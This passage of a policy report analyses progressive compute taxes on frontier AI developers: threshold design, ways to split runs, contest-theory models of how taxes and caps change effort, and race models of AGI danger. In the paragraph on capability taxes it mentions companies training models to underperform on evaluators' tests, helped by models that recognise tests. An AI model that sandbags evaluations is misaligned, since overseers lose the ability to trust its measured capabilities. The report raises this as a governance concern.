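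A relative threshold also makes one developer's tax depend on another's run. A company could lower its own future tax bills by doing one enormous run, even a useless one, because that would raise the threshold for everyone. The threshold could also never fall, because it is based on the largest run to date. If Grok 4 is still the largest, the threshold is a tenth of its compute, or 5 × 10^25, and Claude models that used considerably less than 10^26 might fall below it. Counting only runs from the past year would keep old runs from holding the threshold up, but would not help if a laggard had the year's largest run.

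### Splitting runs and moving compute

Under the example schedule, a company that does a 60-unit training run owes 120. If three companies each did 20 units of the training, passing the partly trained model from one to the next, they would owe nothing. A single company could get a similar result by using 20 units to train a teacher model, 20 to generate data and 20 to train the final model, provided the tax counted each activity separately. A developer could also stay just under the threshold and use the rest of its compute for reinforcement learning or experiments, if those were exempt.

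Casper and colleagues propose accounting rules that would prevent much of this by counting all the compute a developer spends on a project, including teacher models, data preparation and versions it trained and then abandoned. They criticise guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, which leave out abandoned versions. In their European study, Erben and colleagues also propose a narrower count, limited to computation that directly contributes to a deployed model's parameters.

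Casper and colleagues would treat companies that formally collaborate on a model as one developer, so partners could not lower their tax by passing a model between them. They would not count models and data that a developer downloads for free, but they suggest that regulators might still count anything the same developer had released in about the previous six months. Otherwise, a developer could publish a half-trained model and then finish it tax-free. In a race, the exemption would mostly benefit laggards, which could start from someone else's open model and pay tax only on their own additions. A leader that trained a better model from scratch would pay tax on all of it.

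They would also exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as testing for national security dangers, if the developer could justify the exemption to an auditor. Without this exemption, a compute tax would make safety work more expensive. But much reinforcement learning would not qualify, because it makes models more useful as well as safer. The remaining rules cover reasonable estimates, itemised reports, frequent updates, and separate thresholds for cost and compute. The thresholds are separate because a developer can replace computer-generated data with human work, which costs more but uses no compute.

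Some cases would stay unclear. For example, if a year of basic research improves four models, there is no obvious way to divide the compute it used among them.

### Taxing all of a company's compute, or its capability

A tax on a company's total compute would avoid having to divide that compute between models. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company log the hours of chip use and the purpose of every computing job. They intend the logs for verifying a slowdown, but a tax authority could use them too. They think that companies determined to cheat could get around basic logging, and that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. An error of that size would be tolerable for most taxes.

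The government would still have to decide whether to tax computing that serves customers. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, note that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does as work on capabilities. They prefer a rule that excludes some safety and product work but counts most doubtful cases. A tax based on either rule would cover the experiments that a tax on training runs misses. But it would still be a tax on resources, so a company with huge data centres and mediocre models would pay more than a smaller company with better models.

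A tax on capability would fall on the leader by definition. Heim and Koessler accept that capability tests are a better guide to risk than compute, but prefer compute as a first filter because developers can estimate compute before training. Having an estimate that early matters less for a tax, since the government can calculate the tax after the model is finished.

The harder question is which measure to use. A tax could charge more for a lower pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. But Kaplan points out that a developer can make a model's loss look worse at almost no cost, for instance by changing the final phase of pre-training in a way that does not harm the finished product. To look worse on a broad index of capabilities, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie.

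A capability tax would also need to cover unreleased models. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's best internal model in November scored 186.3, about 7 points above Fable 5.2. If only released models counted, a leader could avoid the tax by keeping its best model for internal research. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the companies, and those evaluators could test such models. But a company would have a reason to train its models to do badly on the tests, and this would be easier with models that were better at recognising a test.

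### When the tax does handicap the leader

A tax on training runs handicaps the leader if the leader's run is larger than the laggard's by the measure the tax uses, the threshold rises as runs grow, and the leader cannot cheaply move its computing into something the tax does not cover. The last condition is hard to meet, because a leader that is ahead through better methods probably has more ways to manage with a smaller run.

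When all of this holds, the tax shortens the lead. Suppose the leader has the 30-unit run, the laggard has the 10-unit run, and their methods are equally efficient. With the same prices and budgets, the tax cuts the leader's run to 25 units, which shortens its lead from 8.2 months to 6.8. This six-week loss is as large as the gain in the earlier example.

If Nesov is right about Anthropic's January run, the company with the best models may soon also have the largest run, and would then owe a lot under such a tax. But the tax could fall mainly on rivals that need larger runs to keep up, if Kaplan is right that a developer can stay at the frontier below 10^26.

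## How a handicap changes effort in a single contest

When the tax falls on the leader, effort costs the leader more and the laggard has a better chance of winning. The leader will probably spend less on capability, but the laggard may spend more, so it isn't obvious whether their combined effort rises. In simple contests, that depends mainly on how much luck affects the outcome and on whether the handicap costs the leader money or only makes its results count for less.

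In this invented example, two developers compete once for a prize worth 120. Each unit of effort, which can be thought of as a unit of training compute, costs the leader 1 and the laggard 3, perhaps because the leader owns its data centres and the laggard rents. A unit is equally useful to both, so the leader's advantage is cheaper compute, not better algorithms. With better algorithms, the leader might have had the smaller training run and avoided the tax. The figures are original calculations from standard formulas.

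### Lottery contests

In a lottery contest, a developer's chance of winning equals its share of total effort. A developer that puts in 30 of the 40 units of effort in a race wins 75% of the time. *Heterogeneity, leveling the playing field, and affirmative action in contests* (Chowdhury, Esteve-González and Mukherjee, 2023) surveys the research on contests between unequal competitors, much of which uses this model.

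If the leader's effort is e1 and the laggard's is e2, the leader's expected profit is 120 × e1/(e1 + e2) − e1. The leader keeps adding effort until one more unit would raise its expected winnings by no more than the unit costs. The laggard does the same, which gives two conditions:

- Leader: 120 × e2/(e1 + e2)² = 1
- Laggard: 120 × e1/(e1 + e2)² = 3

Dividing the second condition by the first shows that the leader exerts three times as much effort as the laggard. Adding them gives 120/(e1 + e2) = 4, so total effort is 30, with 22.5 units from the leader and 7.5 from the laggard. For any prize V and unit costs c1 and c2, e1 = V·c2/(c1 + c2)² and e2 = V·c1/(c1 + c2)², so total effort is V/(c1 + c2).

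Now suppose the government taxes only the leader, at 2 per unit of effort. Each unit then costs both developers 3. Each does 10 units, so the race is even. Total effort falls from 30 units to 20, because the leader cuts its effort by 12.5 units and the laggard adds only 2.5.

For any prize and costs, total effort is the prize divided by the sum of the two costs, so it falls whenever either cost rises. Chowdhury and colleagues report a similar result by the economist Marco Runkel, in which raising the favourite's costs makes a contest closer but lowers total performance. A government could also even the race with a subsidy that cut the laggard's cost to 1. Each developer would then do 30 units of effort, and the total would double to 60.

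### Score handicaps

A score handicap discounts the leader's result without raising its costs. For instance, a government choosing an AI supplier might count each unit of the leader's effort as a third of a unit. The leader would then need 30 units to match 10 from the laggard, and in equilibrium they choose those efforts. The handicap therefore raises total effort from 30 units to 40.

A tax and a score handicap that each make the odds even have opposite effects on effort. For the developers, they are the same game. In both, a point of score costs the leader 3, each developer spends 30, and each wins half the time. But under the tax, the government takes 20 of the leader's 30, leaving 10 for computing, while under the score handicap all 30 pays for computing.

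A progressive tax on training is the first kind of handicap. Much of the research on levelling contests is about the second kind, so its finding that handicaps make people try harder doesn't automatically apply to the tax. The score-handicap results for lotteries also have weaker foundations than they might seem to. Yu (2026), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, notes that economists can derive the ordinary lottery from a model of random performance, but mostly lack such a derivation for lotteries biased by head starts, so those models can be criticized as ad hoc. Yu tries to fill this gap by deriving them from general axioms.

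### All-pay contests

In an all-pay contest, the highest effort wins for certain and everyone pays for their effort. This removes the luck, but it also means that no pair of fixed efforts is stable. If the leader always did 20 units, the laggard could do 21 and win, and the leader would then want to do 22. In the model's equilibrium, each developer chooses its effort at random so that the other can't predict it. Real companies needn't literally randomize, since it may be enough that neither knows how large the other's training run will be.

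The laggard will never do more than 40 units, because 40 units cost it 120, the whole prize. The leader can therefore win for certain by doing just over 40, which leaves it a profit of about 80. That fixes the expected profits at 80 for the leader and zero for the laggard, and the efforts follow from them:

- The laggard must break even at every effort *x* that it might choose. The chance that the leader does less than *x* is therefore 3*x*/120, or *x*/40. So the leader's effort is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 40, with an average of 20.
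- The leader must earn 80 at every effort it might choose. The chance that the laggard does no more than *x* is therefore (80 + *x*)/120. At *x* = 0 this is two-thirds, so the laggard stays out two-thirds of the time. Otherwise its effort is anywhere between 0 and 40, and its overall average is 6.7.

Total effort averages 26.7. The laggard wins half of the races it enters, or 17% of all races.

The tax of 2 per unit raises the leader's cost to 3 per unit, the same as the laggard's. The leader can no longer guarantee itself a profit, and the laggard no longer stays out. Each developer's effort now falls anywhere between 0 and 40 and averages 20, so the average total effort rises from 26.7 to 40.

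The tax doesn't change the leader's average effort. That effort has to leave the laggard just breaking even, so it depends on the laggard's costs, which haven't changed. The laggard's effort depends in the same way on the leader's costs, so the tax's only effect on average effort is to increase the laggard's. The leader pays an average of 40 in tax and loses all of its expected profit.

| Average effort | Lottery: leader | Lottery: laggard | Lottery: total | All-pay: leader | All-pay: laggard | All-pay: total |
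|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No handicap | 22.5 | 7.5 | 30 | 20 | 6.7 | 26.7 |
| Tax of 2 per unit on the leader | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Leader's effort counts for a third | 30 | 10 | 40 | 60 | 20 | 80 |

A tax on the prize can have the same effect as a tax on effort. If the government took two-thirds of the prize whenever the leader won, the leader would be competing for 40 at a cost of 1 per unit of effort, which gives it the same incentives as competing for 120 at a cost of 3. Efforts would then match those in the second row of the table, so a steep enough tax on the leader's profits could also make an all-pay race more intense.

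The effect of a head start also depends on how much luck decides the contest. Suppose the laggard can build on a free open model worth 5 units of effort. In the lottery, the laggard does 5 units less, and total effort falls to 25. In the all-pay contest, the leader has to beat the open model as well as the laggard, so its average effort and the total both rise by 5. The odds of winning stay the same in both contests.

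### How much luck reverses the result

Most real races are somewhere between a lottery and an all-pay contest. A standard model, which Chowdhury and colleagues also describe, raises each effort to a power *r* before calculating the shares. With *r* = 1 the contest is a lottery, and as *r* grows, a small advantage in effort becomes more decisive. By *r* = 2, average efforts in the example match those in the all-pay contest.

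| *r* | Odds of winning with twice the rival's effort | Total effort without the tax | Total effort with a tax of 2 per unit on the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 30 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 to 1 | 28.2 | 30 |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 26.7 | 40 |

The tax raises the developers' total effort if *r* is above about 1.44, meaning that a developer who puts in twice as much effort as its rival has better than about 2.7 to 1 odds of winning. Below that threshold, the tax lowers total effort. The exact threshold depends on the costs in the example.

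It is hard to say which side of this line AI is on. Doubling the compute doesn't guarantee a better model. Some of the best recent models came from fairly small training runs, which suggests that luck, or at least factors other than compute, matter a lot. But compute has a fairly predictable effect on a given developer's models, and customers can quickly switch to a slightly better product. If most of the market goes to whoever has the best model that month, small differences in capability could be very valuable.

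### The discouragement effect

The usual argument that competitors try harder in close contests relies on the discouragement effect, in which the weaker competitor sees little chance of winning and gives up, so the stronger one can relax. In the lottery, for example, each developer spent 22.5 when the race was uneven and 30 when the score handicap made it even.

However, Drugov and Ryvkin (2020) argue in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests* that the effect has no robust theoretical basis, at least in one-time contests. In some models, such as those with a score handicap, only the comparison between the competitors matters. Making such a contest more uneven can lower total effort, but they also give an example in which it raises total effort. In other models, such as those with different costs, the competitors' absolute levels matter too. Raising one competitor's costs then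 changes the gap between them and also makes effort more expensive on average.

In the lottery example, changing the costs from 1 and 3 to 2 and 2 closes the gap without changing the average, and total effort stays at 30. The whole fall from 30 to 20 under the tax therefore comes from effort becoming more expensive.

The discouragement effect is strong in all-pay contests, which Drugov and Ryvkin leave out of their classification. The same change of costs, to 2 and 2, raises total effort in the all-pay example from 26.7 to 60. With the tax, each side's cost is 3 and total effort is only 40, but this is still more than 26.7. So the argument that a progressive tax intensifies the race by making it more even is good if the race is nearly an all-pay contest, and poor if it is nearly a lottery.

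### One tax schedule for both developers

A real tax would apply the same schedule to both developers rather than target the leader. For example, the schedule described earlier exempts the first 20 units of effort and charges 3 for each further unit. Each unit then costs the leader 1 up to the threshold and 4 above it, and costs the laggard 3 up to the threshold and 6 above it.

Without the tax, the leader in the lottery would do 22.5 units, but the tax makes the last 2.5 too expensive. If the leader stops at 20, the laggard's condition becomes 120 × 20/(20 + e2)² = 3, so (20 + e2)² = 800 and the laggard does 8.3 units. One more unit would then raise the leader's expected winnings by about 1.24. This is more than the untaxed cost of 1 but less than the taxed cost of 4, so the leader stops at 20.

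Total effort falls slightly, from 30 to 28.3, and the laggard's chance of winning rises from 25% to 29%. Neither developer pays any tax. The tax rate of 3 is far higher than necessary, since any rate above about 0.24 would hold the leader's effort at 20.

The all-pay contest takes a few more steps:

1. The laggard's first 20 units cost 60, which leaves 60 of the prize for units that cost 6 each. It will therefore never do more than 30 units, compared with 40 before the tax.
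2. Thirty units cost the leader 20 + 10 × 4 = 60, so its guaranteed profit falls from 80 to 60.
3. For the laggard to break even at every effort, the leader must be below 20 half the time and between 20 and 30 the other half. Its average is ½ × 10 + ½ × 25 = 17.5.
4. For the leader to earn 60 at every effort, the laggard must stay out half the time, be between 0 and 20 a sixth of the time, and be between 20 and 30 a third of the time. Its average is ⅙ × 10 + ⅓ × 25 = 10.

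The total rises a little, from 26.7 to 27.5. The laggard's chance of winning rises much more, from 17% to 29%. The laggard enters half of the races instead of a third, and when it enters, it is more often near the top of the range. It also pays 40% of the tax, because it sometimes does more than 20 units.

The schedule therefore changes total effort much less than a tax on the leader alone. It lowers total effort by 6% in the lottery and raises it by 3% in the all-pay contest, and mainly changes who wins. A progressive tax could quite possibly make the race closer while leaving the overall scale of AI development about the same.

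### Hard caps

The extreme version of a progressive tax is a hard cap, which forbids any effort above a certain level. *Caps on Political Lobbying* (Che and Gale, 1998) shows that a cap on everyone's spending can increase total spending. In its model, two lobbyists under the same cap compete in an all-pay contest for a political favour, which the politician gives to whichever of them spends more.

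Applied to the example, their formulas give four cases:

| Cap (units) | What the developers do | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
| Above 40 | The same as without a cap | 26.7 |
| Between 20 and 40 | Sometimes go right up to the cap, but with the same average efforts and odds as before | 26.7 |
| Between 13.3 and 20 | Both always go up to the cap | Between 26.7 and 40 |
| Below 13.3 | Both always go up to the cap | Below 26.7 |

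In the third case, a cap of 19 paradoxically raises total effort. If both developers do 19 units, they tie, and a coin toss decides the winner. A 50% chance of winning 120 is worth 60, and 19 units cost the laggard only 57, so it is willing to go up to the cap every time. Without the cap, the leader could have scared it off by threatening to do more. The leader's average effort falls from 20 to 19, but the laggard's rises from 6.7 to 19, bringing the total from 26.7 to 38.

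Che and Gale suggest that limits on research spending could likewise raise the total spent and bring innovations sooner. If so, a cap on AI training runs could speed up the field as a whole.

The paradox needs fairly special conditions, though. Chowdhury and colleagues cite a result by Hanming Fang that a cap never raises total effort in a lottery contest. In the example, a cap of 15 would hold the leader to 15 and bring the laggard up to 9.5, for a total of 24.5 instead of 30. The effect of a cap also depends on what competitors know about each other. *Bid Costs and Endogenous Bid Caps* (Gavious, Moldovanu and Sela, 2002) finds that in all-pay contests where nobody knows how strong their rivals are, a cap raises average effort only if each further unit of effort costs more than the last and there are enough competitors.

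Che and Gale's result also depends on using a coin toss to settle ties. If both developers train at the cap, the one with better algorithms or data will probably win. If the leader always wins these ties, a cap of 15 gives the laggard almost no reason to compete. The laggard's average effort falls to 0.9 and the leader's to 12.2, for a total of 13.1, less than half the total without the cap. The laggard's chance of winning falls from 17% to 2%.

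Other research also finds that tie-breaking affects effort. Goel and Goyal (2023), in *Optimal tie-breaking rules*, find that in contests with some luck, both competitors try less hard the more often ties go to the stronger one. Szech (2015), in *Tie-breaks and bid-caps in all-pay auctions*, finds that in Che and Gale's model, a looser cap combined with a rule that favours the weaker competitor in a tie raises total effort by more than the cap they studied. A compute cap is therefore most likely to intensify the race if the laggard is about as good as the leader at everything except buying compute.

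### Taxes as soft caps

A steep tax above a threshold resembles a cap that a developer can pay to exceed. Economists call this a soft or non-rigid cap. Kaplan and Wettstein (2006), in a comment on Che and Gale's paper, argue that most real caps are soft. Their examples include the luxury tax in American baseball and basketball, which charges teams in proportion to how far their payrolls exceed a limit, and the case of the Israeli politician Ehud Barak, whose party won the 1999 election and then had to pay a $3.2 million fine for breaking campaign finance rules.

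Kaplan and Wettstein show that the paradox disappears when the cap is soft and both competitors have the same costs. Each competitor in effect chooses how much money to spend, including any fines. Because their costs are the same, whoever spends more still gets the higher score. The contest in money is therefore unchanged, and total spending and the odds stay the same. But some of the money now goes on fines, so effort falls.

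In a 2006 reply, Che and Gale accept this but point out that it depends on the competitors having the same costs. If one has lower costs, adding the same penalty to both reduces its relative advantage. For example, a penalty of 3 per unit quadruples the leader's marginal cost, from 1 to 4, but only doubles the laggard's, from 3 to 6. They prove that this makes the competitors spend more in total. In the example, the total, including tax, rises from 40 to 60.

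However, their proof is about spending and shows little about effort, since much of the additional 20 is tax. It also doesn't cover every kind of penalty. Kaplan and Wettstein's result still holds if the fine works through each competitor's own costs, so that it is more expensive for the competitor with higher costs.

For a compute tax, this means that it matters why the leader is ahead and how the tax measures compute. The leader might be ahead because effort is cheaper for it, as in the example so far. Or both developers might pay 1 per unit, with the prize worth 120 to the leader and only 40 to the laggard, perhaps because the leader has more customers to sell to. Without a tax, these two all-pay contests have the same efforts and odds. With a tax they differ:

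| All-pay contest | Leader's effort | Laggard's effort | Total | Laggard's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 20 | 6.7 | 26.7 | 17% |
| Leader has cheaper computing; tax of 3 per unit above 20 | 17.5 | 10 | 27.5 | 29% |
| Leader has a larger prize; tax of 3 per unit above 20 | 16.3 | 5.4 | 21.7 | 17% |
| Leader has cheaper computing; tax of 100% of spending on units above 20 | 17.5 | 5.8 | 23.3 | 17% |

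A tax of a fixed amount per operation evens the race if the leader has cheaper computing, but a tax of a fixed percentage of spending doesn't, because the laggard pays three times as much tax on the same run. Neither tax evens the race if the leader is ahead only because it has more to gain from winning. In the lottery contest, the type of tax and the source of the lead make no difference, because the leader stops at 20 in every case and the laggard never reaches 20.

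In an all-pay contest, even a very steep tax doesn't have the same effect as a hard cap. A hard cap of 15 units gives a total effort of 30 if a coin toss settles ties, while an almost prohibitive tax that starts at 15 units gives only about 22.5. Under the cap, a developer at 15 units can't do any more and has a half chance of winning. Under the tax, its rival can always win by doing slightly more, so the two developers can spend a lot of money on very small differences in effort. Because this makes competing less attractive, both sometimes stay well below 15, and the laggard sometimes doesn't compete at all. This is a reason to favour the tax for anyone who worries that caps intensify races.

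Che and Gale's reply also covers competitors who can replace money with something else. If the leader relies more on money than the laggard does, a cap on money can constrain only the leader. The leader then has to compete in less efficient ways, the race becomes more even, and total costs rise. A compute tax might similarly push a leader with a lot of compute to hire more researchers or buy more data. These would replace some of the lost compute, so the tax would slow AI progress by less than the fall in compute suggested.

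Two later papers find less reason to worry about soft caps. Fu, Wu and Zhu (2023), in *Bid Caps in Noisy Contests*, study contests with luck and several competitors, and treat a soft cap as a tax on effort. They find that total effort is highest with no cap, which implies that neither a hard cap nor a tax would raise it. Olszewski and Siegel (2019), in *Bid caps in large contests*, find that in all-pay contests with many competitors and many prizes, soft caps always lower total effort and hardly change total costs. Their result is less relevant to frontier AI, which has only a few serious competitors.

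### Whether more effort is a good thing

Most of this research takes the point of view of someone who wants as much effort as possible, such as a sports league or an employer. Jörg Franke and co-authors, whose results Chowdhury and colleagues summarise, worked out which score handicaps produce the most effort. If the stronger competitor would put in up to v1 units of effort for the prize and the other up to v2, the best handicap produces a total effort of (v1 + v2)/4 in a lottery and (v1 + v2)/2 in an all-pay contest. In the example, v1 is 120 and v2 is 40, so the maximum totals are 40 and 80. The handicap that counted the leader's effort as a third produced exactly these totals.

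Qiang Fu and Zenan Wu found that with more than two competitors, the best handicap can favour strong, weak or middling ones, depending on whose effort responds most. Banning the strongest competitor might even work best. Suppose the example's leader faced two laggards instead of one. In the all-pay contest, banning the leader would raise total effort from 26.7 to 40, because the laggards would then have an even race. In the lottery, the ban would lower it from 34.3 to 20.

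An organiser with complete control could get even more effort by excluding the laggard and requiring the leader to do 120 units to receive the prize. The leader would then just break even.

A safety regulator could easily want AI developers to put in less effort, because more work on capability brings dangerous systems sooner and leaves less time to prepare for them. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that maximising effort is a questionable goal where effort does harm or wastes resources, and note that the organiser may instead want to minimise total effort or maximise the winner's effort. When a paper in this field recommends a handicap because it makes everyone try harder, a safety regulator should often count the extra effort as a reason against the handicap.

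Total effort may not be the right measure either. If the main danger comes from the single most capable model, the largest effort matters more than the sum. In the all-pay example, the two often move in different directions:

| All-pay contest | Average total effort | Average of the larger effort |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | 26.7 | 22.2 |
| Tax of 3 per unit above 20, for both | 27.5 | 20.6 |
| Hard cap of 15, with a coin toss for ties | 30 | 15 |
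| Tax of 2 per unit on the leader alone | 40 | 26.7 |

The hard cap raises total effort, which is Che and Gale's paradox, but it cuts the largest run by about a third. A regulator who cares most about the frontier might willingly accept the increase in total effort. The graduated tax also makes the largest run a little smaller. The tax on the leader alone is worse on both measures, even though it makes the race completely even.

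A regulator might instead worry about how many developers pass a dangerous level. If that level is 20 units, the graduated tax keeps every developer from passing it in the lottery contest, where the leader stops at 20. In the all-pay contest the tax backfires, because the leader still passes 20 half the time and the laggard does so a third of the time instead of a sixth.

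## How the tax changes the number of developers in the race

Most examples so far have had two developers. But a tax that weakens the leader may also attract new competitors, because companies decide whether to build frontier models partly based on who they would compete against. In two recent models of AI races, races with more developers are usually more dangerous. However, both models assume that all developers are identical, so their results are hard to apply to a tax on one leader.

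### When a third developer enters a lottery

In a lottery contest, a newcomer's first unit of effort gives it a chance of winning of about 1/N, where N is everyone else's total effort. If the others exert 40 units in total and the prize is worth 120, that first unit is worth about 120/40 = 3. The newcomer enters if a unit of effort costs it less than 3.

With two developers in the race, total effort is the prize divided by the sum of their unit costs. A third developer's first unit of effort is then worth that sum, so it enters if its own unit cost is lower. *Asymmetric Rent-Seeking with More Than Two Contestants* (Stein 2002) and *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying* (Fang 2002) solve the lottery for any number of unequal competitors. With *n* active developers, total effort is the prize times (*n* − 1), divided by the sum of their unit costs.

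Suppose a unit of effort costs the leader 1, the laggard 2 and a third developer 3.5. The third developer stays out, because 3.5 is more than 1 + 2. Now the government taxes the leader at 1 per unit, which raises its cost to 2. The other two costs add up to 4, so the third developer enters. These figures are original calculations:

| Lottery contest | Leader | Laggard | Third developer | Total effort | Total as a fraction of the prize |
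|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 26.7 | 13.3 | 0 | 40 | 0.333 |
| Tax of 1 on the leader, with entry impossible | 15 | 15 | 0 | 30 | 0.250 |
| Tax of 1 on the leader, with entry possible | 14.9 | 14.9 | 2.1 | 32 | 0.267 |

The third developer's entry reverses a fifth of the fall in total effort. It could never reverse the whole fall, because the third developer wants to compete only while total effort is below 120/3.5, or 34.3 units.

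The third developer might also stay out of the race. If the prize were worth $120 billion, its 6.7% chance of winning would be worth about $8 billion and it would spend about $7.5 billion, leaving an expected profit of roughly $530 million. A company that had to spend more than this on hiring researchers and collecting data before its first serious training run would not enter. But if the leader bought fewer chips, chips might become cheaper for everyone else, which would make entry easier.

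When the tax schedule applies to everyone, whether the third developer enters depends on where the exemption ends. If the first 20 units are exempt and the rate above that is 3, the leader stops at 20 units and the laggard does 14.6. The total of 34.6 is just high enough to keep the third developer out. If the exemption were 15 units, the leader would stop at 15 and the third developer would enter, bringing the total to 32. Nobody would pay tax in either case.

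The leader could also add a developer to the race by splitting in two to stay under the exemption. If the two companies were independent, each with a unit cost of 1 and a 20-unit exemption, both would do 20 units and the laggard would do 9. Total effort would be 49 units instead of 34.6, so the split would more than cancel the slowdown.

### Entry and exclusion in all-pay contests

In an all-pay contest, the same tax doesn't draw in a third developer. *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions* (Gale and Stegeman, 1994) restates the equilibrium for competitors of unequal strength, in which only the two strongest compete. In the example, the tax raises the average total from 45 units to 60 because it makes the leader and laggard equally strong. Each sometimes goes as high as 60 units. The third developer can't profitably go above 34.3, so it has less reason to enter than the low average efforts might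 suggest.

If the tax pushed the leader's cost above 3.5, the third developer would enter but the leader would drop out, so there would still be two active developers. Total effort would average only 26.9.

Driving out the leader can also have the opposite effect. *Rigging the lobbying process* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1993) showed that a politician who wants lobbyists to spend as much as possible may do best to exclude the one who values the favour most. This is because of the discouragement effect, as in the earlier all-pay example of banning a leader who faced two equal laggards.

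Excluding the leader raises total effort only if the developers behind it are close to each other. If the three strongest developers have costs c1, c2 and c3, from strongest to weakest, total effort averages (120/2c2) × (1 + c1/c2) with the leader and (120/2c3) × (1 + c2/c3) without it. When the first two costs are 1 and 2, a ban on the leader raises the total only if the third developer's cost is below about 2.43. Even if the leader's cost were almost zero, the third developer's cost would have to be below about 1.62 times the second's. Dario Amodei has described the leading US companies as rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that AI could meet this condition.

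Fang showed, however, that the result doesn't hold in lotteries. In the example with costs of 1, 2 and 3.5, banning the leader would cut the lottery total from 40 to 21.8. *A note on the Exclusion Principle* finds that the result also fails when the organiser can't tell the competitors apart in advance and treats their strengths as independent draws from the same distribution, if that distribution meets a standard technical condition. This exception is less relevant to AI, because a government usually has some idea who is ahead.

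Gale and Stegeman also found that an organiser who can handicap the leader should never exclude it. Their rule requires the leader to beat everyone else by a fixed margin. The leader responds by adding the margin to its effort, and the odds of winning stay the same. In the example, a margin of just under 60 units would raise the average total effort from 45 to almost 105. A safety regulator would probably count that increase against the rule.

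*Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Contests* likewise finds that the organiser has no reason to exclude competitors once it can choose the best handicaps. It also finds that the best handicaps draw more competitors into lotteries, where luck plays a larger part, than into all-pay contests. So a handicap on the leading AI developer is more likely to attract newcomers when luck matters a lot, which is also when newcomers add least to total effort.

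### More developers sharing the same resources

Contestants in these contests choose only how much effort to make. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) instead let firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety makes its AGI less likely to be catastrophic but delays it. They find that when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and less to safety, so AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

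They also find a critical number of firms, below which a firm can expect to gain from AGI and above which firms keep racing even though AGI has a negative expected value. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number.

A small model made for this report shows how this can happen, though the paper's model may differ in its details. Each developer spends a share *x* of its resources on speed, and *x* is also the chance that its AGI would be catastrophic. If the winner's AGI is safe, the winner gains 1 and the others gain nothing. If it is catastrophic, everyone loses 1. Each developer's AGI arrives at random, at a rate proportional to its spending on speed. A lone developer spending everything on speed would take five years on average, and developers discount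 the future at 5% a year.

With *n* developers, the equilibrium satisfies (1 − 4*x*)(1 + *nkx*) = *kx*(1 − (*n* + 1)*x*), where *k* is 4 with normal resources and 8 if every developer's resources double. The last column divides a pool equal to three developers' normal resources:

| Developers | Chance that AGI is catastrophic, normal resources | Doubled resources | Fixed pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.3% | 15.5% | 13.7% |
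| 2 | 22.4% | 21.6% | 21.9% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 26.7% | 26.9% | 26.6% |
| 5 | 27.8% | 28.2% | 27.5% |

The effect of giving developers more resources depends on whether there are fewer or more than three of them. With fewer than three, each expects to gain from AGI, so impatience is one reason to hurry. More resources bring AGI sooner anyway, which weakens that reason and lets developers spend a larger share on safety. With more than three, each expects to lose from AGI, so going slowly has the benefit of postponing the loss. When everyone has more resources, one developer's restraint delays AGI by less, and developers spend a larger share on speed.

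With normal resources, a developer in the four-way race expects to lose about 0.07. If it dropped out and the others carried on as before, it would expect to lose about 0.20, because it would still suffer from any catastrophe but could no longer win. Dziuda gives the same explanation in an article by UChicago Harris (2026). *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a different model, in which firms in a "suicide region" invest as fast as possible despite expecting to lose money.

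In the small model, the critical number is 2 + 1/*D*, where *D* is how bad a catastrophe would be for the developers, relative to how good winning would be. If *D* were 10, the critical number would be 2.1, so three developers would be too many. If *D* were 1/4, it would be six. Nobody knows which value is closer to how AI companies see the stakes.

A compute tax that took resources equally from every developer would delay AGI. It would also make AGI more dangerous if the race had fewer developers than the critical number, and safer if it had more. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that "the answer isn't always to tax or restrict resources", and suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A progressive tax does almost the reverse, since it takes resources from the largest developers and leaves small ones room to compete.

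### The value of arriving a month earlier

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a model to estimate the effect of adding labs to the race. The model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to spend on capability research. Safety research always gets 5%, so labs race by taking compute away from customers.

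The labs compete for a commercial prize in a logit contest. If lab *n* finishes the takeoff period at date T_n, its chance of winning is e^(−κT_n) divided by the sum of the same expression over all labs, so only the gaps between dates matter. The parameter κ measures the advantage of finishing earlier, and each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ. Gan uses κ = 0.075, so a year's head start multiplies the odds by about 2.5.

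A catastrophe at any lab wipes out every lab's stake. In a race between equal labs, each settles on the research share at which

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

- V is the value of a month, meaning how much safer one more month of delay would make the whole takeoff period if all the labs slowed down. A value of 1% means that the delay lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.01, which makes survival about 1% more likely in relative terms.
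- N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%. A lab that speeds up gets the full benefit of earlier income but carries only one Nth of the industry's hazard, so it demands N times as much safety in return for a month's delay.
- The last term is the pull of the contest. N − 1 is the number of rivals a lab could take the prize from, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value if it survives. In the baseline, the prize is worth three times as much as each lab's other business, so with three labs π is 0.5.

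The condition comes from comparing what one lab loses and gains by arriving a month earlier. The loss comes from the industry's hazard, which rises by V/N because only that lab's research has changed. The lab gains r from discounting and κ(N − 1)π/N from better odds. Setting the loss equal to the total gain and multiplying by N gives the formula.

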